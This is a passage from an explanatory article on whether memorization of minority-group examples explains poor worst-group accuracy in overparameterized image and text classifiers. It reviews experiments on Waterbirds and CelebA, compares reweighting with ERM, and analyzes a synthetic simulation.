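# Memorization of minority-group examples as an explanation for poor worst-group accuracy in overparameterized models

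## What are minority groups and worst-group accuracy?

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories using a rule learned from a training set of labeled pictures. Training sets often contain shortcuts. If nearly every duck in the training set floats on water, then water predicts the label "duck" almost as well as the duck itself does, and a classifier that relies on the water will misclassify the occasional duck standing in a wood. Researchers measure such failures by dividing the test pictures into groups and computing the accuracy in each. The lowest figure is the worst-group accuracy, which can be very low even when overall accuracy is excellent. One proposed explanation is that a model large enough to fit every training picture can memorize the few ducks in woods, the minority group, without learning the feature that would classify other ducks in woods correctly.

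### Labels, attributes and features

A classifier might be trained to sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A picture of a mallard in a bamboo forest would have the label *y* = "waterbird" and a land background, which the classifier is not asked to predict. If most waterbirds in the training set appear against water and most landbirds against land, the background is a spurious attribute, written *a*, because it goes along with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. A group is the set of pictures that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the mallard picture belongs to the group "waterbirds on land".

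Labels and attributes describe a picture, but a classifier's input is only the pixels, so it has to predict the label from features, the parts of the input that carry information. The core feature, here the bird, determines the label in every group. The spurious feature, here the background (such as bamboo), predicts the label for most training examples but not in every group. For a mallard on a lake, both features indicate the correct label, so a classifier can use either. For the mallard in the forest, the background indicates the wrong label, so the classifier has to use the bird.

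Majority groups are those in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label, and the others are minority groups. In the bird example, the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout the research on this explanation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built one of them, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which includes each bird's species and a pixel-level outline. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and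 broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

The team chose every background, so it could also put half of the test birds of each label on each background. The test set therefore has 642 waterbirds on land, far more than the training set has.

CelebA consists of real photographs, and nobody designed its correlation. According to MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page, it has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no annotations per picture. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used the blond hair annotation as the label and the "male" annotation as the spurious attribute, and they kept the dataset's official division into training, validation and test pictures. The test set therefore has only 180 blond men, so each mistake on one of them changes that group's accuracy by more than half a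 percentage point.

*Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on a training method for data of this kind, lists the counts for every group. Its totals and smallest-group counts match those Sagawa, Koh and colleagues reported.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
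| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | All groups | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| CelebA | All groups | 162,770 | 100% | 19,962 |

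The word "minority" fits Waterbirds, where the two minority groups together make up 240 images, or 5% of the training set, but it fits CelebA poorly. If blond hair is associated with women and non-blond hair with men, then non-blond women are a minority group by definition, even though they are the largest of the four groups. Gender predicts hair color well only for men. About 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with about 24% of the women, so predicting that every woman is blond would be wrong about three times out of four. In practice, "the minority" in CelebA means blond men.

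Waterbirds and CelebA both remain in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, uses Waterbirds. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined a range of such benchmarks and found that Waterbirds and CelebA met its criteria, while several others did not. It also found that methods' scores on the two correlate only mildly, so a finding on one may not carry over to the other.

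### Average error and worst-group error

A model's error on a group is the share of that group's pictures that it labels wrongly, and its accuracy is 100% minus the error. Average error is the same share taken over all pictures. Worst-group error is the largest of the group errors:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\big]$$

Here *w* is the model, *x* is a picture, and *g* runs over the groups. The 0-1 loss inside the brackets is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expectation is the mean of this loss over the group.

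The Waterbirds test set is balanced but the training set is not, so Sagawa, Koh and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this weighted average, compared with 50% on the unweighted test set.

Suppose a test set has 4,795 new pictures in the same proportions as the training set. The table compares that background rule with a hypothetical model that makes some use of the bird.

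| Group | Pictures | Background rule: correct | Invented model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,498 (100%) | 3,463 (99.0%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 (0%) | 110 (59.8%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 (0%) | 14 (25.0%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 (100%) | 968 (91.6%) |
| All | 4,795 | 4,555 (95.0%) | 4,555 (95.0%) |

The invented model and the background rule both have an average accuracy of 95%. The invented model misclassifies three of every four waterbirds on land, and the background rule misclassifies all of them. Correcting all 42 of the invented model's mistakes on that group would raise its average accuracy only to 95.9%. Real networks show the same kind of gap. One that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

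### Two ways to train

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))$$

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and ERM minimizes the sum of the losses over all training examples. The 56 waterbirds on land account for only about 1% of the terms in that sum, so a model that cannot fit every example can misclassify them without increasing the sum much.

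Reweighting is the obvious remedy. It multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, written $\hat{p}_g$:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))$$

In Waterbirds, each picture of a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and each picture of a landbird on land gets about 1.4, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. These weights give the four groups equal total weight. Training this way requires knowing the group of every training picture, but the model doesn't need that information at test time.

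Weights in the training objective matter when a model has to trade some errors against others. An overparameterized model does not have to, because it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example correctly, which is called interpolation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues point out that a model whose average training loss is close to zero also has a training loss close to zero on its worst group, so an objective that stresses that group has almost nothing left to correct. Any failure of such a model is therefore a failure to generalize from the training pictures to new ones.

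"Large" in this setting means large relative to the training set. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can interpolate the Waterbirds training set if it has 6,000 features, although a model of that size is tiny by current standards.

### Two models with perfect training accuracy

Suppose two models both label all 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly. One of them does this mostly by recognizing the birds. In a few images the bird is half hidden or oddly posed, and the model fits those using incidental details of the picture, but such images occur in every group.

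The other model classifies 4,555 images correctly by recognizing their backgrounds. For each of the remaining 240, it has memorized a detail unique to that image, perhaps the exact arrangement of stems behind the mallard. Because the detail appears in no other image, the model can use it to reverse its prediction for that image without changing any others.

When both models are given a new image of a mallard in a different forest, the bird-recognizing model predicts "waterbird". The background-recognizing model detects land and has no memorized exception that matches the image, so it predicts "landbird". Both models have 100% training accuracy, but they differ in their accuracy on new images of waterbirds on land.

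The second model memorizes its 240 exceptions, in the informal sense that it fits each one through details peculiar to that example, so the fit does not carry over to similar new examples. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which added epicycles, or orbits within orbits, to explain why some planets sometimes appeared to move backward, but kept the mistaken assumption that the Earth was at the center.

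The best-known statement of the explanation is in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which uses "memorizing" to describe large models that make no training errors on the smallest groups but many test errors on them. Memorization here is inferred from the models' accuracies. A model could have the same accuracies if it learned something that the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set happen to share and that new ones lack. Telling these cases apart requires a more exact measure of memorization than training and test accuracy.

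### What the explanation claims

The explanation is really three claims, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. Large models fit the minority-group training examples by memorizing them.
2. This memorization replaces use of the core feature. Once the model has fitted the exceptions individually, training gives it no further reason to rely on the bird.
3. Greater capacity makes the problem worse, because a larger model has more room to memorize.

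Memorization need not replace learning the core feature. A model might memorize a handful of difficult mallards and still classify the other pictures by the bird. Or it might fail to learn the bird for an unrelated reason, such as backgrounds being easier to learn, and memorize the exceptions as a result. Bayat and colleagues claim that memorization does replace this learning, writing that it can bring the training loss to zero, "leaving no incentive to learn robust, generalizable patterns". The natural test of this causal claim is to prevent memorization and see whether the model then learns the core feature.

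The claim about capacity compares models of different sizes, and it depends on how they were trained. Under ERM, even a small model can do badly on waterbirds on land, because errors on so few examples add little to the average loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found poor worst-group error under ERM at every size they tried. They make the claim for reweighted training, where a small model that misclassifies the minority incurs a large loss, but a large model can reach a low loss by memorizing the minority examples. Even under reweighting, the capacity claim could fail while the other two claims hold. There are only 56 waterbirds on land, and if the smallest model in a comparison can already memorize them, making it larger need not change worst-group accuracy.

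## What happens on Waterbirds and CelebA as models grow?

To test whether larger models have higher worst-group error, researchers train models of different sizes on the same data and compare them. Sagawa and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2020, using reweighted training on CelebA and Waterbirds. Worst-group error was much higher once the models were large enough to fit every training picture. Later researchers, who mostly trained their models differently, often found that increasing model size did not raise worst-group error, or even lowered it.

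### Reweighted models of increasing size

On CelebA, the team trained ResNet10s, small convolutional networks with ten layers. They varied the width, which sets how many features each layer computes, from 1 to 96. They trained each network for 50 passes through the training set, with only a weak penalty on large weights. Worst-group error was unstable from one pass to the next, so they averaged it over the last ten.

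The Waterbirds models were simpler. The team started with a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept its weights frozen. This network turns each picture into a list of numbers, *x*. From that list the team computed *m* random features. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, with weights drawn at random, and any negative sum becomes zero. The only part that learned from Waterbirds was a logistic regression on these features:

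$$\hat{y}=\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)\big)$$

Here *W* holds the fixed random weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and β holds the *m* learned weights. The team varied *m*, the size of the model, from 1 to 10,000. A model with 90 features has only 90 learned weights, too few to fit all 4,795 pictures, but a model with several thousand features can fit them all.

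On both datasets, the lowest worst-group test error came from a model too small to fit the training set. On CelebA, it came from the smallest network, which had width 1 and a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training pictures and 25.6% on the test pictures. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so chance could move that figure by several percentage points, but a rise of about 35 points is far too large to be noise.

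On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 random features, with a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% on the test set. Models with fewer features did worse, so worst-group error first falls and then rises as models grow. The best model with zero training error still had a worst-group test error of 42.4%, or about 272 of the 642 waterbirds on land.

Average test error, by contrast, was lower for the large models on both datasets. Someone choosing a model by its average error would therefore choose a large one without seeing that its worst-group error was higher.

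### The same models without reweighting

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the team repeated both series with ERM, leaving everything else the same, and found poor worst-group error at every size. This rules out the idea that small models are simply safer for minority groups.

| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, zero training error | ERM, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | rises above 60% | above 50% |
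| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

The large reweighted models did about as badly as the ERM models. On Waterbirds, the difference between 42.4% and 44% is roughly ten test images. Reweighting greatly reduced worst-group error in small models but hardly reduced it in models that fit every training image. Increasing model size therefore hurts worst-group accuracy only relative to a small reweighted model, because small models trained without reweighting already had poor worst-group accuracy.

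Small models' lower worst-group error comes with a higher average error. The reweighted CelebA network of width 1 had an average test error of 11.3%, compared with 4.6% for the ERM network of width 96, which is about 1,300 more mistakes over the 19,962 test pictures. The small network misclassified at most 46 of the 180 blond men, whereas a worst-group error above 50% would mean more than 90. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the classifier is for.

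On Waterbirds, ERM reached its lowest average error, 4.2%, with 6,000 random features. That model already fit every training image, so its extra capacity was useful as measured by average error.

### From training accuracy to memorization

The large models had their highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, but made no mistakes on those groups in training. Sagawa and colleagues infer from this that the models memorized the training examples from those groups.

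The small models' results show that the training data contain patterns that work fairly well for every group. A large model could use those patterns too, since a network of width 96 can represent nearly anything that a network of width 1 can by leaving its extra features unused. It could then memorize only the pictures that the small network gets wrong, which are at most 12.4% of any group. That would give zero training error and a much lower worst-group test error, but training evidently leads to a different solution.

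This is good evidence that large models fit the minority in a way that generalizes poorly, but weaker evidence that they ignore the core feature. The background-recognizing model described earlier would misclassify nearly all new waterbirds on land, but the best of the large Waterbirds models classified 57.6% of them correctly, so it must have been using something about the bird. The large CelebA networks, with errors above 60%, come closer to the background-recognizing model, although they too seem to have labeled a good share of blond men correctly.

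High test error on a small group can also come from having too few examples. A flexible classifier might generalize badly from 56 pictures of waterbirds in forests whether or not the background misled it. One could separate the two causes by removing the information in the background and retraining the whole series of models. Sagawa and colleagues did this with synthetic data and found that increasing model size no longer hurt worst-group accuracy, but they did not do it with the photographs.

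Groups of real pictures can also differ in how many of their labels are wrong. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels. A model that fits every training picture also fits the mislabeled ones, and even a few of those could matter in a group of 56.

The direction of causation is also unresolved. Sagawa and colleagues favor the explanation that large models might rely on the background because that leaves fewer pictures to memorize. They also mention that an accurate rule based on the core feature may exist but be more complex, so training does not favor it. Memorization would then be a consequence of relying on the background. Both explanations predict zero training error and high test error on the smallest groups, so comparing models of different sizes cannot show which is correct.

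### Larger models under ERM

Many datasets lack the group labels that reweighting requires, so Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied model size under ERM alone in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used a much wider range of models. Their image models came from three standard families of convolutional networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet). They also trained BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs.

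Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence often appear in contradicting pairs, so they are a spurious feature. The smallest group, with 1,483 of the 205,357 examples, consists of pairs in which the first sentence implies the second even though the second contains a negation word.

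The team varied depth and width separately. Some models started from random weights, while others were pretrained on a large general dataset and then trained further on the new task. All of them trained until they fit the training data completely or nearly so. The team also reshuffled the pictures among the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions fixed, to check that the trends held up.

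| Starting point | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Error falls with size | No clear change | Error falls with size |
| Random weights | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

None of the entries shows an increase in worst-group test error. The largest improvement that Pham and colleagues highlight is on Waterbirds, where going from a pretrained ResNet18 to a pretrained ResNet152 reduced worst-group error by about 18.39%. A second CelebA task, in which earrings are the spurious feature for predicting lipstick, also showed no clear change with model size.

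They reasonably advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, but ERM is still a poor way to protect the worst group. In their comparison, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.47% on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group, had reached 84.6% in earlier work. On CelebA, the figures were 58.41% for ERM and 88.3% for group DRO.

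Absolute worst-group accuracy also varies a good deal between set-ups. The ERM network in the original Waterbirds paper reached 60.0%, about 20 percentage points more than the one in this comparison. The trend within one series of models is therefore more informative than a comparison between papers.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Under ERM, where their results can be compared, Sagawa and colleagues and Pham and colleagues largely agree. Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds and found that worst-group error decreased at first, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features. Their ResNet10 series on CelebA also improved slightly and leveled off near 50%. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found poor worst-group results at every size. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether larger models hurt the worst group because Sagawa and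 colleagues found this harm only under reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use.

What the 2021 paper adds is the improvement in pretrained models, and here "size" means something different. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, every model received the same frozen description of each picture. Adding random features made it easier to fit individual pictures but supplied no new information about the birds. A pretrained ResNet152, by contrast, describes the picture differently from a ResNet18, and its description may well make the bird easier to recognize. A series of pretrained models therefore changes both the capacity to fit the training set and the quality of the features. (A later section takes up the significance of the frozen features.)

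The pretrained models were also all well past the size at which capacity matters most. LaBonte and colleagues count 11.2 million parameters in a ResNet18 and 58.1 million in a ResNet152, or about 2,300 and 12,000 for each Waterbirds training picture, so even the smaller network could easily memorize the 56 waterbirds on land. The 2020 CelebA experiment instead ranged from networks that could not fit all the training pictures to networks that could.

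The pretrained Waterbirds models are a counterexample to the claim that every increase in size makes a model memorize more and generalize worse to minority groups. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that reweighting stops helping once a model can fit every training example. Beyond that point, a larger model may do better or worse for other reasons, including the quality of its features.

### Size experiments since 2021

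Later work has mostly changed the conditions of the 2020 test instead of repeating it. The two reweighted series are therefore still the most direct evidence for the narrower claim, though they used small or very simple models.

The closest to a modern version of this experiment is by LaBonte and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments labeled as toxic or not). They used six sizes of one family of image models, ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters. They trained without early stopping so that any harm from overfitting would show.

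They balanced the classes rather than the groups. On Waterbirds, this gives waterbirds and landbirds equal influence but can leave the proportions of land and water backgrounds within each class unchanged. Only about 5% of the waterbirds are on land both before and after such balancing, so the background remains a strong cue.

With a suitable method of balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12% among models that fit all their training data and 40% among models that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well after the networks were large enough to fit every training image. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better on the worst group and sometimes did worse, with the most severe declines on CivilComments.

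The team also reran the ResNet series from Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes made the benefit of model size much larger. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at all sizes but didn't change the trend. So two studies of the same architectures could report quite different effects of size just because one balanced its classes.

These findings are evidence against any general rule that large models fail minority groups, but they contradict the 2020 result less directly than LaBonte and colleagues suggest. Their paper describes the 2020 experiments as ERM training of ResNet-18 networks, but those experiments used reweighting, on ResNet10 networks and on random features.

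Another of their results resembles the 2020 pattern. On CelebA and CivilComments, they gave the smaller class more weight in the loss or showed its examples more often. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. The team believes that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class, which on CelebA is blond men. Here the extra weight lost its effect as a single model trained for longer, whereas in 2020 it lost its effect as the models grew.

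Theorists have turned to ERM, where Bombari and Mondelli write in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) that the effect of overparameterization is less well understood than under reweighting. They measure a model's reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the blue background. If the model's output still correlates with the original label "boat", the model must be using the background.

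They prove that a very wide random-features model gives almost the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, even when nobody adds such a penalty. The strength of the equivalent penalty is

$$\lambda_{\text{equiv}}=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, 2*d* is the number of input dimensions, *m* is the number of random features and λ is the penalty that the researcher chose. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ describe the linear and nonlinear parts of the function applied to each random sum, the role that ReLU plays in the Waterbirds models.

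If λ is zero, the second term in the brackets and *m* both vanish, but the first term remains. In their analysis, a positive penalty of moderate strength generally leaves some reliance on the spurious feature. A wide model therefore keeps relying on the background, and widening it further changes almost nothing. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, one common choice of function gave an equivalent penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

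This matches the flat ERM curves on Waterbirds but does not fully explain them. The theorem covers regression with a squared loss, and its assumptions exclude ReLU. It also applies only when *m* is much larger than *n*, so it cannot describe what happens as a model first becomes able to fit all its training data. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analyzed a related linear model trained on data from two groups and also found differences in test error between groups that adding parameters does not remove.

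In the broadest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match pictures to text, without training them on the benchmarks. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Such a model classifies a CelebA picture by comparing it with captions like "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and picking the closest caption. The paper also tested the models on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a nearby object are both spurious features for the type of car.

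Across all the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always did better.) But larger models are often trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. On average, worst-group accuracy was 0.56 percentage points lower with the larger network on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars, though the UrbanCars differences varied widely, and the larger network did better almost as often as it did worse. The larger network was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons.

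These models never fitted the training images of either benchmark, so memorizing the minority examples in those images cannot explain the results. Even without that kind of memorization, average accuracy can improve with model size while worst-group accuracy stays the same or falls.

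## How do group sizes and feature noise change the outcome?

Groups of photographs can differ in many ways, so Sagawa and colleagues also ran their model-size experiment on synthetic data, where they could set the group sizes and the noise in each feature. Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the majority groups were much bigger than the minority groups and the spurious feature had low enough noise relative to the core feature. The simulated groups resemble those in Waterbirds but match those in CelebA poorly.

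### The simulation

Each synthetic example has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both equal to either +1 or −1. In place of pixels it has 200 numbers. The 100 core coordinates are noisy copies of the label, and the 100 spurious coordinates are noisy copies of the attribute:

$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}I_{100}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}I_{100})$$

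Here **1** is a list of 100 ones, and the noise in each coordinate is independent and normally distributed. The noise variance is 100 for the core coordinates and 1 for the spurious ones. Each core coordinate is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, so it is almost useless on its own. The spurious-core information ratio, $r_{s:c}=\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, is therefore 100. A higher ratio means that the spurious feature is less noisy relative to the core feature.

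The training set had 3,000 examples and a majority fraction, $p_{\text{maj}}$, of 0.9. Each of the two majority groups, where *a* equals *y*, had 1,350 examples, and each minority group had 150. As on Waterbirds, the models were reweighted logistic regressions on random features, with no penalty on large weights.

The results were similar to those on photographs. Worst-group test error was lowest, at 28.5%, for a model too small to fit the training data. In very large models it leveled off at around 55%, even though their average error was lower than that of small models. A model with 80 random features had low error on all four groups, while one with 10,000 fitted every training example and did very well on new majority examples but badly on new minority ones. The simulated groups differ only in *y* and *a*, so mislabeled or unusually difficult minority examples cannot explain this gap,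 and the large model must have been relying on the spurious coordinates.

As a control, the team removed the spurious signal by centering those coordinates on zero instead of on *a*. An overparameterized model then had the lowest worst-group error, so a noisy core feature alone is not enough to make larger models worse.

### Varying the group sizes and the noise

The team next varied the majority fraction (0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) while keeping the total at 3,000 examples. Increasing model size did more harm at higher fractions. At 0.5, where all four groups are the same size, overparameterized models had lower worst-group error than every small model.

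They set the information ratio to 0.1, 1 and 100 by changing only the noise in the spurious coordinates, which left the best error achievable from the core coordinates unchanged. Again, increasing model size did more harm at higher ratios, and small models outperformed large ones only when the ratio was about 1 or more.

| Change to the data | Worst-group error of small models | Worst-group error of large models |
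|---|---|---|
| Higher majority fraction | Rises | Rises more |
| Higher information ratio | Hardly changes | Rises |

Average test error improved with model size in every case.

Reweighting probably explains why the information ratio has so little effect on small models. When the four groups have equal weight, the spurious attribute does not predict the label. A model that cannot memorize the minority examples therefore gains little from using the spurious coordinates, no matter how little noise they contain.

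A higher majority fraction hurts small models too, probably because they have fewer minority examples to learn from. The total number of examples is fixed, so raising the fraction from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts each minority group from 750 examples to 15. The sweep therefore changes both the proportion and the number of minority examples, and it cannot show how much of the harm comes from each.

### Counting the points to memorize

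The simulation is relevant to the idea that large models rely on whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorize. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the minority examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorize the examples whose core coordinates are too noisy to indicate the right label, which Sagawa and colleagues call "outliers" in their slides. Both features are equally easy to compute in the simulation, so the main difference is how many examples each leaves to memorize.

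The simulation's settings allow a rough count. Averaging the 100 core coordinates divides the noise variance by 100:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(y,\tfrac{100}{100}\right)=\mathcal{N}(y,1)$$

This average has the wrong sign only if noise shifts it more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction, so it has the right sign about 84% of the time. A rule that uses only the core feature therefore leaves about 476 of the 3,000 examples to memorize. The average of the spurious coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it almost always identifies *a*. A rule that uses only the spurious feature gets all 2,700 majority examples right and leaves the 300 minority examples to memorize.

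By this count, relying on the spurious feature leaves fewer examples to memorize than relying on the core feature when the majority fraction is 0.9, but more when minority examples make up over about 16% of the data. The published sweep is consistent with this at a majority fraction of 0.5, where the spurious rule would leave 1,500 examples to memorize and large models did best. The sweep doesn't show exactly where the reversal occurs, because the nearest fractions tested were 0.7 and 0.9.

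A real model can also use both features at once, so a sudden switch is unlikely. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on data like these adds the two averages, giving the spurious one a weight *k* that grows with the majority fraction:

$$\hat{y}=\operatorname{sign}\big(\bar{x}_{\text{core}}+k\,\bar{x}_{\text{spu}}\big),\qquad k\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}}$$

The table gives the approximate number of training examples that each rule gets wrong when the information ratio is 100. The last column is the error that the mixed rule would have on new minority examples.

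| Majority fraction | Core only | Spurious only | Mixed rule | Mixed rule's minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 476 | 1,500 | 476 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 476 | 900 | 416 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 476 | 300 | 210 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 476 | 30 | 29 | 90% |

At a majority fraction of 0.9, the mixed rule has a minority error of 54%, close to the simulation's plateau of about 55%. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the calculation ignores errors in estimating the weights from 3,000 examples and assumes that memorizing an example doesn't affect predictions for new ones. But the calculation suggests that reliance on the spurious feature should increase gradually with the majority fraction.

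The mixed rule also helps explain why the team found that large models could already do worse than small ones at an information ratio of about 1, which the simple count fails to predict. When the ratio is 1, both features are equally noisy. At a majority fraction of 0.9, using the spurious feature alone would leave about 681 examples to memorize, while using the core feature alone would leave 476, so the simple count predicts that a large model will rely on the core feature. But a rule that gives the spurious average about 0.6 times the weight of the core average leaves only about 340 examples, and it misclassifies roughly 37% of new minority examples. Some reliance on the spurious feature can therefore reduce memorization even when relying on it entirely would increase it.

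All these counts rely on the assumption that every memorized example is equally hard to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues drop that assumption in their proof for a linear model, where they measure the difficulty by the size of the model's weights.

### Other kinds of minority group

Unequal group sizes do not always make larger models worse on the minority group. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but whose outputs depend on those inputs differently. An input therefore doesn't indicate its group the way an image's background can. They found that for random-features models trained with ERM, overparameterization always improves performance on the minority group.

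This fits the control experiment, in which large models did best once the spurious signal was gone. It does not contradict the simulation, which used reweighting and had a spurious feature. The type of model also matters. Maity and colleagues analyzed ordinary linear regression on the same kind of data and found that increasing the model's size made minority predictions worse when the noise was low.

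Subramonian and colleagues analyze a setting closer to the simulation, since their minority group has additional features that do not vary in the majority group. They found that the minority error of very large models depends on the ratio of input features to training examples, and tends to be highest when the two are about equal. The lasting gap between the two groups appears only at some of these ratios, and it shrinks as the share of core features rises. Sagawa and colleagues fixed the ratio at 200 input features to 3,000 examples and the share of core features at half, so their two sweeps do not test whether either one changes the outcome.

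The outcome also depends on where the noise enters. In the regression problem that Bombari and Mondelli analyze, the label depends directly on the core feature plus random error, so the spurious feature adds no information once the core feature is known. With enough examples and no penalty on large weights, linear regression on this problem does not, on average, rely on the spurious feature, although the penalty that gives the lowest average error leaves some reliance on it. In the simulation, the core coordinates are only a noisy measurement of the label, so the spurious attribute adds information about most examples.

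### Comparing the simulation with Waterbirds

Waterbirds has a majority fraction of 0.95, which lies between two of the values in the sweep. A rule that uses only the background therefore leaves 5% of the training pictures to memorize. A rule that uses only the bird would leave fewer only if its training accuracy were above 95%. That may not have been achievable in the 2020 experiment, where the best small model misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group.

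The simulation does not match Waterbirds exactly. Its two minority groups are equal in size, whereas in Waterbirds one is more than three times the size of the other. The information ratio is even harder to transfer, because photographs have no noise variance for the bird or the background that one could measure directly. The noise settings also leave out the possibility that recognizing the bird takes a more complex rule than recognizing the background.

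### Why CelebA does not fit

Blond women and non-blond men, the two groups in which gender agrees with hair color, make up 55% of the CelebA training set. Labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond would get 73,016 of the 162,770 pictures wrong, while labeling everyone non-blond would get 24,267 wrong. The simulation's large models had the lowest worst-group error at a majority fraction of 0.5, but the large reweighted CelebA networks did much worse than the smallest one. The majority fraction therefore does not explain the CelebA result.

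In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out that the more likely label in Waterbirds changes with the background. About 85% of the training birds on water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those on land. In CelebA, "non-blond" is the more likely label for both genders, so *SAGE* (2026) lists only blond men as a minority group.

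Blond men are rare partly because blond hair is rare. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate this cause from the spurious correlation by splitting the probability of a label into three factors:

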